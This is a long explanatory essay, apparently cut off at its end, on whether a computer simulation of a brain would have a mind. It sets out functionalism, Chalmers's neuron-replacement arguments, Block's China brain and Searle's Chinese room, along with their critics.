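# Is a simulated brain a brain? Substrate-independence and the arguments for and against it

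## What it means to say that a simulated brain is a brain

A brain simulation is a computer model whose states track the states of a brain. The program stores numbers for quantities such as the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each connection, and uses them to calculate the numbers for the next moment. Some philosophers and scientists hold that such a model, if it left out nothing relevant, would think and feel, because a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The standard objection is an analogy with simulated rain. Reichert's June 2026 essay, *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, quotes the philosopher John Searle as saying that people who expect a computer model of consciousness to be conscious make the same mistake as someone who expects a model of London's rain to soak them.

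The claim that a simulated brain is a brain can mean at least three things.

Nobody who says that a simulated brain is a brain means that it is a bodily organ, made of tissue that needs oxygen and sits in a skull. The computer contains no lipids, and a program that tracks the mass of simulated molecules does not acquire their mass.

Saying that a simulated brain is a brain could mean that it belongs to the same functional kind, meaning that it does what brains do. Many ordinary words classify things by function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice. Whether a simulated brain qualifies depends on what one takes a brain's function to be. A stomach's function is to digest food, so a computer model of a stomach is not a stomach even in this sense, because it doesn't digest any. If a brain's function is to turn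 signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, by way of memory and thought, then a model with the right connections to a body might do all of it.

The claim could also mean that the model has the mind that the brain has, including its beliefs, memories and phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when feeling pain.

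The remark about storms refutes the claim that the model is an organ. It counts against the model's having a mind only if minds are like wetness, which is missing from a copy of a storm's pattern because the copy contains no water. Whether minds are like that is disputed. Reichert argues that it begs the question to deny that a brain model is conscious merely because it is a simulation, or to affirm that it is conscious because it simulates a brain. A person may also grant that the model does everything a brain does and still deny that it feels anything. Inferring that the model has a mind from how it works requires a theory of what minds are.

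### Functionalism and its computational form

Functionalism is the theory most often used to fill the gap. It holds that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, meaning its causes and its effects on other states and on behaviour. Similarly, a mousetrap is a mousetrap because of what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version of the theory. In this version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning.

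The philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to state such a theory without using any mental words at all. One replaces each mental term with a variable and asserts that something answers to it:

There are states *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* such that bodily injury tends to cause *x*; *x* tends to produce *y*, *z* and *w*; and *x* tends to produce wincing or moaning.

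Here *x* replaces pain, and the other letters replace the belief, the desire and the anxiety. A serious theory would need many more clauses, or far too many things would satisfy it. But even this toy version mentions injury and wincing without mentioning neurons. According to functionalism, whatever has states related in this way is in pain, whether those states are the firing of nerve fibres in a human or changes in the silicon of an imaginary Martian.

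Multiple realizability is the idea that the same kind of state can occur in different materials. For example, one clock keeps time with a pendulum and another with a quartz crystal. The older identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, seems to rule this out for minds. It would mean that a creature without our sort of neurons could never share our pains, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation. Functionalists regard that as a kind of chauvinism about species.

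Substrate-independence is the further claim that a mind can be realised in any material that supports the right organisation. In *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant gives the example of emulators, programs that reproduce all the relevant workings of an old games console on a modern computer. Someone who plays an old game on an emulator is really playing it, although no part of the original console is present. But not every material can support the right organisation. A mousetrap can be made of wood, steel or plastic, but not of smoke. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, ascribes to the philosopher Rosa Cao the view that only biological material can do the functional work that minds require. Someone who holds this view can accept substrate-independence as defined here and still deny that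 a computer could realise a mind.

Computational functionalism adds a claim about which roles matter. They are computations, so that running the right computation is enough for a mind. Ask why a desktop machine lets its owner write a letter, and the answer is that it runs a word-processing program; the make of the machine hardly comes into it. Hilary Putnam, who did most to launch the view in the 1960s, modelled mental states on the states of a simple computer, which a table of rules of the following form defines completely:

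If the machine is in state *S*ᵢ and receives input *I*ⱼ, it goes into state *S*ₖ and produces output *O*ₗ.

On this model, believing that it will rain is a disposition to pick up an umbrella after looking at the forecast, when combined with another state, wanting to stay dry. Putnam preferred a version in which the table gives probabilities for the next state and the output, but the principle is the same.

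Functionalism is distinct from its computational form, though many readers took them for one doctrine because Putnam introduced functionalism through machine tables. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes computational functionalism as the combination of two views. Functionalism is the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, and computationalism is the view that the brain's functional organisation is computational. One can hold either without the other.

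Piccinini's case rests on ordinary mechanisms. An engineer explains an engine's power by the functions of its parts, such as the camshaft's function of lifting the valves, and by how the parts fit together. This explanation is functional, but nobody thinks the engine is computing anything. The same is true of hearts, stomachs and refrigerators. On Piccinini's account, a mechanism computes only if its function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. A digit is a state that belongs to exactly one of a finite number of types, each with its own effect on the machine, and the order of the digits affects the result. Bites of food do not fall into such types. Even if someone sorted them into, say, protein bites and fat bites, digestion would not be precisely sensitive to the order in which one eats them.

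Whether a brain resembles a refrigerator or a computer in this respect is an empirical question. Neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* lists some workings of the brain that may not be computations in the standard sense: continuous electromagnetic fields, freely diffusing neurotransmitters, and fine-grained timing (a standard computation depends only on the order of its steps). A functionalist who thought consciousness depends on these workings would have a functionalist reason to doubt that a digital model is conscious.

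### The argument, premise by premise

With these distinctions in hand, one can write out the case for the simulated mind.

1. What mind a system has depends only on its functional organisation.
2. The part of a brain's organisation that matters to its mind is a computation.
3. A digital model can carry out that computation.
4. So a digital model that carries it out has the mind that the brain has.

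The conclusion follows from the premises, so all the serious disagreement is about whether the premises are true. Two of them are easy to misread as stronger claims than they are.

Premise 1 has to cover experience as well as belief and memory, and some people are functionalists about thinking but not about feeling. The premise does not require, though, that a pain be nothing more than a causal role. It is enough for the argument if the laws of nature ensure that systems with the same organisation always have the same experiences. Pelczar defines functionalism loosely enough to include people who believe this but think experience is something over and above organisation.

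Premise 2 is also weaker than the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. Piccinini points out that the slogan, taken literally, implies that the brain stores and executes programs. It also implies that an inactive brain could still have a mind, much as a computer keeps its programs when it is turned off. (He does not find this absurd, since people in dreamless sleep have minds too.) But many mechanisms, including many artificial neural networks, compute without a stored program, and premise 2 is true if the brain is such a mechanism.

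There is also a way round premise 2. Reichert observes that even if the roles that make up a mind are not computations, a computer suitably connected to the world might still fill them by computing, much as a self-driving car steers by a model it builds of its surroundings. On that view, the case for a mind is stronger when a brain model has a robot body than when the same model runs alone in a data centre.

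### One machine for every computation

Support for premise 3 comes from Alan Turing's universal machine, a founding idea of computer science. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Different tables make different machines, such as one that adds and one that sorts names. He then described a single machine that can do the work of all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that this universal machine stores a description of another machine on its own tape as a list of instructions, and follows them to do whatever that machine would have done. It needs only a memory and a mechanism that reads and carries out instructions. Nearly every modern computer has this design, which is why one laptop can run both a word processor and a chess program without being rewired.

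The simulation may run much slower than the original and need much more memory. One participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that a naive simulation of an iPhone's processor, circuit by circuit and in real time, would take roughly a billion billion operations a second. But running slower doesn't change the answers, so if what matters in a brain is an ordinary computation, a big enough digital computer can carry it out.

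Enthusiasts sometimes claim that the Church–Turing thesis guarantees that a computer can simulate a brain, without first establishing that the brain's activity is computable. The philosopher Jack Copeland named this error the Church–Turing fallacy, and Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, traces it through several well-known writers. The thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is about calculation, meaning what a person could work out by rote with pencil and paper. It implies that a universal machine can do any such calculation, but leaves open whether the activity of a brain is a calculation. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for example, wrote that a standard computer with enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Read strictly, this is false. There are only as many programs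 as there are whole numbers, but vastly more functions from strings of symbols to strings of symbols, so most of these functions have no program. One well-defined function without a program is the function whose value is 1 if a given Turing machine eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever.

Piccinini rejects the argument that brains are computable because everything physical is. He replies that any truly random process is a counterexample, and that the equations of physics mostly concern continuous quantities, which a digital machine approximates. Forecasters approximate the weather every day, and nobody infers that the atmosphere is a computer. Even if every physical process did turn out to be a computation, that would be as true of stomachs as of brains, so computation could no longer explain what is special about minds.

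Universality also does not support premise 1, the claim that organisation is all that matters. Shawn Mikula, a neuroscientist who works on preserving brains, had doubted that a simulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. A participant in the LessWrong discussion accused him of not understanding elementary computer science, arguing that a universal machine can simulate any other, so it can reproduce whatever the brain's neurons do. Another participant objected that universal computability does not logically imply functionalism. Mikula then joined in and explained that he had assumed a perfectly accurate simulation from the start. Whether that simulation would be conscious was his question, and it cannot be settled by a theorem about computers.

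### Where the opponents get off

Computational functionalists accept all three premises. Their opponents leave the argument at different points.

One of Searle's objections concerns the idea of computation that premises 2 and 3 share. He and Putnam, who had by then rejected his own earlier view, argued that one can match the steps of almost any program to the changes in almost any object. Piccinini's example is matching the steps of a web browser to the changes in a desk. If nothing constrains the matching, then whether something computes depends on who is describing it, and a mind can hardly depend on that. Answering this objection requires a theory of implementation, an account of when a physical system really carries out a computation.

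Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on features of living organisms. Seth describes this as the idea that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he challenges premise 2 with examples of neural activity that is not computation. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates people who think an ordinary computer could never match even a frog in behaviour and general functional sophistication from people who think it might do so and still not be conscious. The first group can accept functionalism, but anyone who thinks the computer could match the frog at every level of organisation and feel nothing must reject premise 1. Pelczar reads the philosopher Ned Block as holding this latter view, because Block thinks biology contributes something non-functional to consciousness.

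Another group focuses on the physical computer that runs the model. Mikula grants premise 3, that the simulation performs the brain's computations, but denies that this is enough for consciousness. His reason is that the computer's logic gates affect one another in a very different pattern from neurons, and he suspects that consciousness depends on the physical pattern. Defenders of integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system, reach a similar conclusion through a more mathematical argument. People in this group may accept premise 1 if "organisation" means the causal organisation of the hardware, but they reject premise 2.

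Finally, someone who accepts every premise may still doubt that a particular model satisfies premise 3, because the model may copy the brain too coarsely or reproduce only the brain's outward responses.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 completed the survey. *Survey Results* reports that 33.0% of the 1,020 who answered the question on consciousness accepted or leaned towards functionalism, including 29.5% who chose only that view. Functionalism was the most popular of the listed views, ahead of dualism at 22.0% and the identity theory at 13.3%. The question did not distinguish computational functionalism from other kinds, so the figures bear on premise 1 but don't show how many philosophers accept premise 2.

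Of the 1,016 answers to a question on mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a brain, 27.5% were "survival" and 54.2% were "death". The question was whether the person survives, so the answers don't show how many respondents reject simulated minds. A philosopher can believe that the emulation would be fully conscious but would be somebody else. The answers about teletransportation suggest that this distinction matters. In that case the copy is made of new matter but is otherwise an ordinary human being, whose consciousness few would doubt, yet 40.1% answered "death" and 35.2% "survival".

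Two other results are more relevant. When asked which kinds of thing include some conscious members, 39.2% of respondents accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 26.8% towards excluding them. But when asked about Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules, 67.1% answered that there is no understanding and 17.9% that there is. Someone could consistently include future AI systems and deny that there is understanding in the room, since a functionalist may think that the room has the wrong organisation and that some future machine will have the right one.

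## The case that a mind is an organisation any material can carry

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most detailed defence of premise 1, the claim that a system's mind depends only on its functional organisation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), he defines a system's causal topology as the pattern of how its parts' states depend on one another, regardless of what the parts are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, swapping a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one, and replacing a small part with another that does the same local job.

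Most properties are not organisational invariants, because they depend on more than a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Flying depends on height, so an aeroplane can keep its causal topology on the ground without flying. Digestion depends on chemistry. If an engineer gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that preserved the causal pattern, the system would at some stage stop digesting, because it would no longer break down food and extract energy from it. Similarly, a tube of toothpaste stops being one if somebody fills it with peanut butter.

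A running simulation is a physical process in which a machine's circuits and voltages affect one another. If its parts affect one another as the target's parts do, it shares the target's causal topology. It must then also share the target's organisational invariants, which are the properties that depend only on causal topology. In Chalmers's terms, the simulation replicates these properties and only simulates the others. So such a simulation of a brain thinks if thinking is an organisational invariant.

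To connect causal topology with computation, Chalmers uses an abstract machine whose total state is a list of values. Each value belongs to one part, and a rule for each part determines its next value from the current list and inputs. Such a machine could describe a brain by giving every neuron a place in the list. Any physical system that really carried out the computation would then have a component for each neuron, and its components would depend on one another as the neurons do. This works only if a finite number of each neuron's states matter. Chalmers thinks that is likely, because a brain full of random noise could hardly rely on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejects this step. In *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), he argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

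Chalmers argues that belief, learning and perception, unlike digestion, are preserved in any system with the same causal topology. He relies on the analysis by Lewis and others that identifies these mental states by their causes and effects, and systems with the same causal topology share the same arrangement of causes and effects. He makes an exception for knowledge and anything else that depends partly on the surroundings. Knowing that it is raining requires rain, so copying a brain reproduces only the brain's contribution to that knowledge.

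Chalmers doubts that anyone can define the feel of a headache by what headaches do, so he needs a separate argument to cover phenomenal consciousness. That argument is a thought experiment about surgery.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Several philosophers had already imagined a brain in which artificial parts gradually replace neurons, including Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980 and Tom Cuda in 1985. Both were arguing against Searle, who holds that the right organisation is not enough for a mind without the right biology. Cuda's title, *Against Neural Chauvinism*, extends the functionalists' charge of chauvinism from species to cells.

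In *What Is a Mind?*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff argues that if a device replaces one part of a brain and keeps up its causal role, experience stays the same. The same reasoning applies to each further part. At the end none of the original brain remains, but the causal pattern is still there, and therefore so is the mind. A sceptic about artificial brains, however, will not grant the first step, that replacing one part leaves experience unchanged.

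In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) instead assumes that the sceptic is right and looks for absurd consequences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Suppose that a being called Robot has the same organisation as a conscious person, neuron for neuron, but feels nothing because it has silicon chips in place of neurons. The person is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow, hearing the crowd shout and feeling a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of the person's neurons with a chip. Tiny devices convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones for the chip, and convert its output back into the signals the neuron would have sent. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron and can link the two chips directly. This continues until no neurons are left and the person is a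 copy of Robot. Every chip does what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

If Robot feels nothing, experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would take the patient from a full field of experience to none, and a surgeon could turn the patient's consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump, and any particular threshold would be arbitrary.

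Suppose, then, that experience fades. Chalmers calls a patient about halfway through the series Joe. Joe sees the uniforms as a faded pink, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a twinge where the headache was. But because he has the same organisation as the original person, he exclaims at how bright the uniforms are, complains about the noise and claims to see many shades of red that his experience no longer distinguishes. If a belief is a state with certain causes and effects, Joe believes everything he says, so he isn't lying. He is conscious, rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he feels.

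Chalmers argues that this is unlike anything known about conscious beings, though he does not call it a contradiction. People's experience also fades as they fall asleep, but so does their ability to tell things apart, and a drowsy person does not believe she is wide awake. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. He concludes that it is more reasonable to suppose that Joe's experience is as vivid as the original person's, and that Robot's is too.

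Searle had imagined the halfway stage differently. His patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. He knows what is happening but cannot say so. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could constitute this knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when the patient was enjoying the basketball, and nobody supposes that the chips are having horrified thoughts of their own. If the same activity could accompany the thought "Nice basketball game" in one brain and "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" in another, beliefs would not depend on how the brain works.

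### Switching between two circuits

The fading argument does not rule out that Robot is conscious but sees blue where the person sees red. A patient halfway between them might see purple, and would not be badly wrong about anything, since his colours would still be vivid and distinct. Chalmers uses another thought experiment, which he calls dancing qualia, to rule out this kind of difference.

If the replacements are made a tenth of the brain at a time, at least one step must change the patient's experience noticeably, because red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. Surgeons could install a silicon circuit that does exactly the job of the neurons replaced in that step beside those neurons in the patient's head, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the circuit to the rest of the brain. The apple on the patient's desk would look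 red when the neurons are in use and, on the sceptic's assumptions, blue when the circuit is.

If we flip the switch several times while the patient stares at the apple, the colour the patient experiences would change back and forth without the patient noticing. The two circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain, so the patient cannot start in surprise, remark on the change or shift attention to it. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that the colour never changes.

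Chalmers adds that if experience did depend on such details of construction, the colours everyone experiences might be switching all the time, because the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons keep doing the same jobs. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on life can resist this comparison, because a neuron with new molecules is still a living cell and a chip is not. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line at living cells, but biological naturalists think they have one.

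The argument does not cover every case. A copy that ran much faster or slower than a brain could not share circuits with it, which matters because a computer simulation might well run slowly. Chalmers replies that one can run the thought experiment on a normal-speed version of the copy. That leaves only the possibility that speed alone changes how things feel, which he sees no reason to believe. The argument also cannot rule out that very slight differences in shade depend on the material, since nobody would notice them. In the 1990s Chalmers considered dancing qualia the more powerful of his two thought experiments, but according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), he now puts more weight on fading qualia.

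If the arguments succeed, they support the weaker form of premise 1, which leaves open whether experience is something more than organisation. Chalmers calls this position nonreductive functionalism.

Chalmers extends the argument from a head full of separate chips to a program running on one computer by continuing the replacements. A tiny clerk takes the place of each neuron and does its job by hand. One clerk then takes over the work of two, keeping written records of each neuron's state, and the mergers continue until a single clerk maintains a vast set of records. Chalmers argues that as long as the records keep the causal pattern of the neurons, the system of marks on paper will have the brain's experiences, though the clerk won't share them. It is reasonable to be less sure of this than of the chips, because each chip acts directly on its neighbours, whereas a mark on paper affects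 another mark only through the clerk. Defenders of integrated information theory think this difference in physical causation is decisive.

### What critics of the replacement argument deny

Both thought experiments depend on the principle that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in her own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, describes a brain for which the principle would be false. In this brain, the visual cortex at the back sends signals to an introspective module near the front. If a surgeon altered the back of the brain in a way that changed experience but left these signals unchanged, the module would register no difference. Schwitzgebel admits that the model is too simple.

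Some neuroscience supports the same conclusion, though. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. In a 2024 draft of the paper on fading qualia, Mogensen observes that this activity need not involve the frontal areas that produce introspective judgements, so on Lamme's theory experience and judgement could fail to match even in a healthy brain. Theories on which experience requires activity across the whole brain fit Chalmers's argument better, and the dispute between the two kinds of theory is unresolved.

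Ned Block denies that Joe is healthy. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes by which Joe judges his own experience are misfiring, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers says these processes work as well as the original person's because they have the same organisation. Block replies that this assumes what is in dispute. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair but would not be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument, since something very odd is plainly going on in Joe's case.

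*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) makes a related objection: the argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness, and they have no reason to trust what a partly silicon being reports about its inner life. The chips also have the same outputs as the neurons by stipulation, so Joe will say that nothing has changed whether or not anything has, and his report is no evidence either way. Chalmers remarks that there is no point in performing the experiment because the outcome is certain, which undermines his claim that Joe's report would be hard to dispute as evidence.

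Without the testimony, Chalmers still has the general principle that rational beings are roughly right about their own experience. But all the evidence for it comes from beings with ordinary brains, and applying it to Joe assumes that the chips don't affect how well introspection works. Chalmers presents the argument as a way of weighing a view's unwelcome consequences, not as a proof. Anyone who believes Robot is unconscious seems to have to accept one of two uncomfortable possibilities, either that consciousness disappears suddenly or that someone like Joe could exist.

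Mogensen's own reply is designed to avoid both. Suppose that a vivid experience is a pattern of activity in a brain, in the way that water is H₂O, so that the same pattern in another material would not be that experience. As the surgeon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing in the patient's skull is still a brain. Baldness is vague in the same way, since no particular hair's loss makes a man bald and some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Around the middle of the replacement, there is no fact of the matter about whether the patient still has a brain, and so none about whether he has the vivid experience. He doesn't have a duller experience either, because that would be a different pattern of activity, which is not present. So Joe, as Chalmers describes him, does not exist, and there is no single neuron whose replacement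 definitely ended the patient's consciousness.

This will not satisfy people who think there is always a definite answer to whether something is conscious, as Chalmers is inclined to think. Mogensen replies that humans evolved from single cells by tiny steps, so a sharp boundary between conscious and non-conscious beings is hard to believe there too.

The reply faces a more specific problem if the surgeon starts by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information. We would then expect the patient to hear and feel normally but see nothing, while insisting that he can see, which would make him as badly mistaken as Joe. To avoid this result, Mogensen supposes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole, so hearing cannot stay conscious while sight drops out of the same overall pattern. In the 2024 draft, Mogensen calls the need for this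 assumption the reply's greatest weakness. But Chalmers is in a poor position to object to the assumption, because he has defended the same view of experience elsewhere.

The same draft includes a reply to readers who think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On their view, some particular replacement must end the patient's experience. Mogensen compares this with writing out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might likewise keep its vivid content while whatever carries that content decays, and then stop. The analogy makes a sudden disappearance intelligible, but it gives no independent reason to think that brains work this way.

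Other critics, including Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith, doubt that the surgeon could begin at all, because silicon may be unable to do a neuron's work. Chalmers replies that his principle concerns only systems with the same organisation as a conscious brain, so if no silicon system can have that organisation, none is a counterexample. This protects the principle, but if the critics are right, it is useless to anyone who hopes to build a mind out of silicon.

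The researcher Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation is only a description of what a machine does, objects that a chip which copies a neuron's electrical firing leaves out the metabolism that matters. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a chip is not functionally equivalent to a neuron, because neurons have metabolic processes bound up with consciousness, and that Chalmers assumed the equivalence he needed to establish.

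A functionalist can reply that if this metabolism influences the signals a neuron sends, a chip that ignores it is a bad replacement and the surgeon needs a better one. If it influences nothing outside the neuron, removing it could alter the patient's experience only in a way the patient would never notice, so the objection requires someone like Joe after all. Lerchner's objection is therefore a strong one against chips that copy only the firing. Against a chip that also reproduces every effect of metabolism on other cells, it works only if the patient's experience can change while their judgements about it stay the same.

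### A nation in place of a brain

Chalmers's opponents have a thought experiment of their own. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) imagines a body like a human one with a hollow head. Inside the head are a bank of lights that show the signals from the sense organs, buttons that drive the muscles, a notice board that displays the current state as a letter, and a crowd of little men. Each man carries out one line of a machine table. One, for instance, waits until the board shows G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the letter to M. Together they carry out a table that describes a real person, so the body behaves as that person would.

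In the larger version, the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens with two-way radios do the work of the little men, and satellites display the letters to everyone. An hour is long enough because a system's organisation includes what it would have done if its inputs or states had been different. Block also rejects the objection that a nation would be too slow. He argues that there could be intelligent creatures whose conversation people could follow only through time-lapse film, and nobody would deny that they had minds because they were slow.

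According to functionalism, the nation is in pain whenever it is in the state the table assigns to pain. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be the nation. If there isn't, pain is not a state in the table, and functionalism is false.

The usual answer is that brains look no more promising. Chalmers says it seems just as counterintuitive that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, yet they do. Block had anticipated this answer, and he grants that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" is no more obviously capable of experience than a crowd of little men. But he argues that people know they have both brains and experiences, which gives them overwhelming reason to set aside their doubts about brains but not about the nation. Block is right about this difference, and it entitles him to go on doubting that the nation feels anything, but it isn't evidence that the nation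 feels nothing.

Block supports his intuition about the nation by comparing it with another imagined case. Creatures far smaller than an electron fly tiny spaceships so that fleets of them behave exactly like ordinary atoms. Human colonists arrive, eat food and breathe air made of these fleets, and after a few years their bodies are made of them too. Block thinks the colonists would still feel pain as before, so little people inside a system do not by themselves rule out a mind. He distinguishes the two cases on the grounds that the colonists still have human psychology and neurophysiology, whereas the nation has no neurophysiology and may not even process information as a human does. A neuron-by-neuron simulation falls between these cases, since it would process information as the brain does but lack the brain's physical make-up. Block's comparison therefore gives less reason to doubt that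 the simulation has a mind than to doubt that the nation does.

The nation is also a poor match for Chalmers's principle. Each citizen stands for a line in a table rather than a neuron, and the whole nation has only one state at a time, the letter on display. A brain has a very different causal pattern, in which billions of cells have their own states. A billion citizens also couldn't carry out a table that distinguished every state of a brain, because just thirty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a billion joint states.

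One can repair the example by giving each person the job of one neuron. A participant in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, points out that China's 1.4 billion people are too few for a brain with over 80 billion neurons, so one must imagine a bigger population or a smaller brain. The repaired nation does have the right organisation, and Chalmers accepts that it would be conscious. His own method of replacing neurons one at a time leads to the same conclusion if the replacements are people with radio links to the rest of the brain. Someone who finds Joe impossible therefore has a reason to believe in the conscious nation, and someone who is certain that a nation feels nothing has a reason to think that Joe is possible. Philosophers differ on whether Joe or the conscious nation is harder to accept, and neither thought experiment settles the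 question.

### Whether a simulation has the same reasons to call itself conscious

Another argument for functionalism starts from people's grounds for thinking that they are conscious. One version supposes that all of reality, including human beings, is a simulation running on some unknown machine. People could not inspect the machine, but they would presumably still be conscious. Block considered a similar argument, in which X-rays reveal that a man's head contains thousands of trained fleas that carry out his machine table. It seems the man would then have to admit that a head full of fleas can have experiences. Block replies that posing this case is like asking an atheist what he would say if he turned out to be God. Someone who knows that he has experiences, and doubts that heads full of fleas have them, therefore doubts that his own head is full of fleas.

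A participant in the same online discussion offers a more careful version, in which introspection responds only to the brain's causal workings at some level of detail. A good enough simulation preserves those workings, so its introspection leads to the same beliefs about its own experience. If only the brain is conscious, its belief that it is conscious is true and the simulation's is false, although both arose in the same way. The truth of the brain's belief then looks like a coincidence.

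Block objects to drawing conclusions from what such systems say. He argues that the best explanation of the screams and winces of a head full of little men is that somebody designed the system to mimic human ones. This is convincing when the designer aimed at the behaviour, but less so when the designer copied the neurons and never considered what they would make the body say. A report of pain from such a simulation has the same pattern of causes as a human's report. Yet the simulation's scream has a complete explanation that does not mention pain, so a sceptic can accept that explanation without concluding that the simulation feels any.

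The sceptic can also object that the argument is circular. It relies on the brain and the simulation having the same grounds for the same belief. But a woman in pain may say that the pain itself is her ground for believing she is in pain. If the simulation feels nothing, it lacks this ground, even if its processing matches hers exactly. Anyone who insists that the grounds must be the same because the processing is the same has already assumed that only organisation matters.

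This reply has to deal with the coincidence, and a biological naturalist can do so. A real wound and a painted one may both lead a bystander to believe that an actor is hurt. When the wound is real, it causes the belief, so it is no coincidence that the belief is true. Similarly, if pain is a biological process, it can cause a woman's belief that she is in pain, while in the simulation some other process has the same effect. A functionalist will answer that any process with all the causes and effects of pain is pain, but the argument was supposed to support that claim.

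## The case that computation is only a description of a machine

The surgeon in the replacement argument preserves every causal relation among the brain's parts and changes only the material. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a computer program preserves much less than that, however closely it simulates a brain. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that the man didn't eat it, although the story never says so.

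Searle imagines running the program by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols to one another by shape. The people outside call one batch the story, another the questions, and the symbols he hands back the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He is running the program just as a computer would, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by shape) but no semantics (meanings for those symbols).

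The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every step in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the marks on paper carry out their own computation and should have a second mind, separate from the man's. If so, we can't infer anything about that mind from the man's ignorance of Chinese. But Searle can fairly ask for a reason to believe in the second mind other than that the right program is running, since the dispute is about whether running the right program is enough.

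### The brain simulator and the water pipes

One reply to the Chinese room argument concerns a simulated brain. Suppose that instead of using information about restaurants, the program simulates, synapse by synapse, the sequence of neuron firings in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is understanding a story and answering questions about it. It could even run many processes in parallel, as a brain does. Supporters of this reply ask what could differ, at the level of the synapses, between the computer's program and the brain's. They say that if we deny that the machine understands, we should also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

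Searle finds this a strange thing for a believer in strong AI to say, because the view's appeal was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to its hardware, so one could understand minds without studying neurons. This is a fair point against Schank's kind of research, but it has no force against someone who thinks the organisation that matters is that of the neurons.

His main answer is another thought experiment. The man now operates a system of water pipes joined by valves, with one connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up in an English rule book which valves to turn on and off. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the far end of the pipes. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and neither do the pipes. If someone objects that the man and the pipes understand it together, the man could memorise the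 layout and carry out all the firings in his imagination.

According to Searle, the brain simulator simulates the wrong things about the brain. It reproduces the form of the neuron firings, which he calls a "formal shadow", without the brain's causal power to produce mental states. A formal pattern by itself can only produce its own next stage while the machine is running. The hardware may have other powers, but they are irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on hardware that lacks them.

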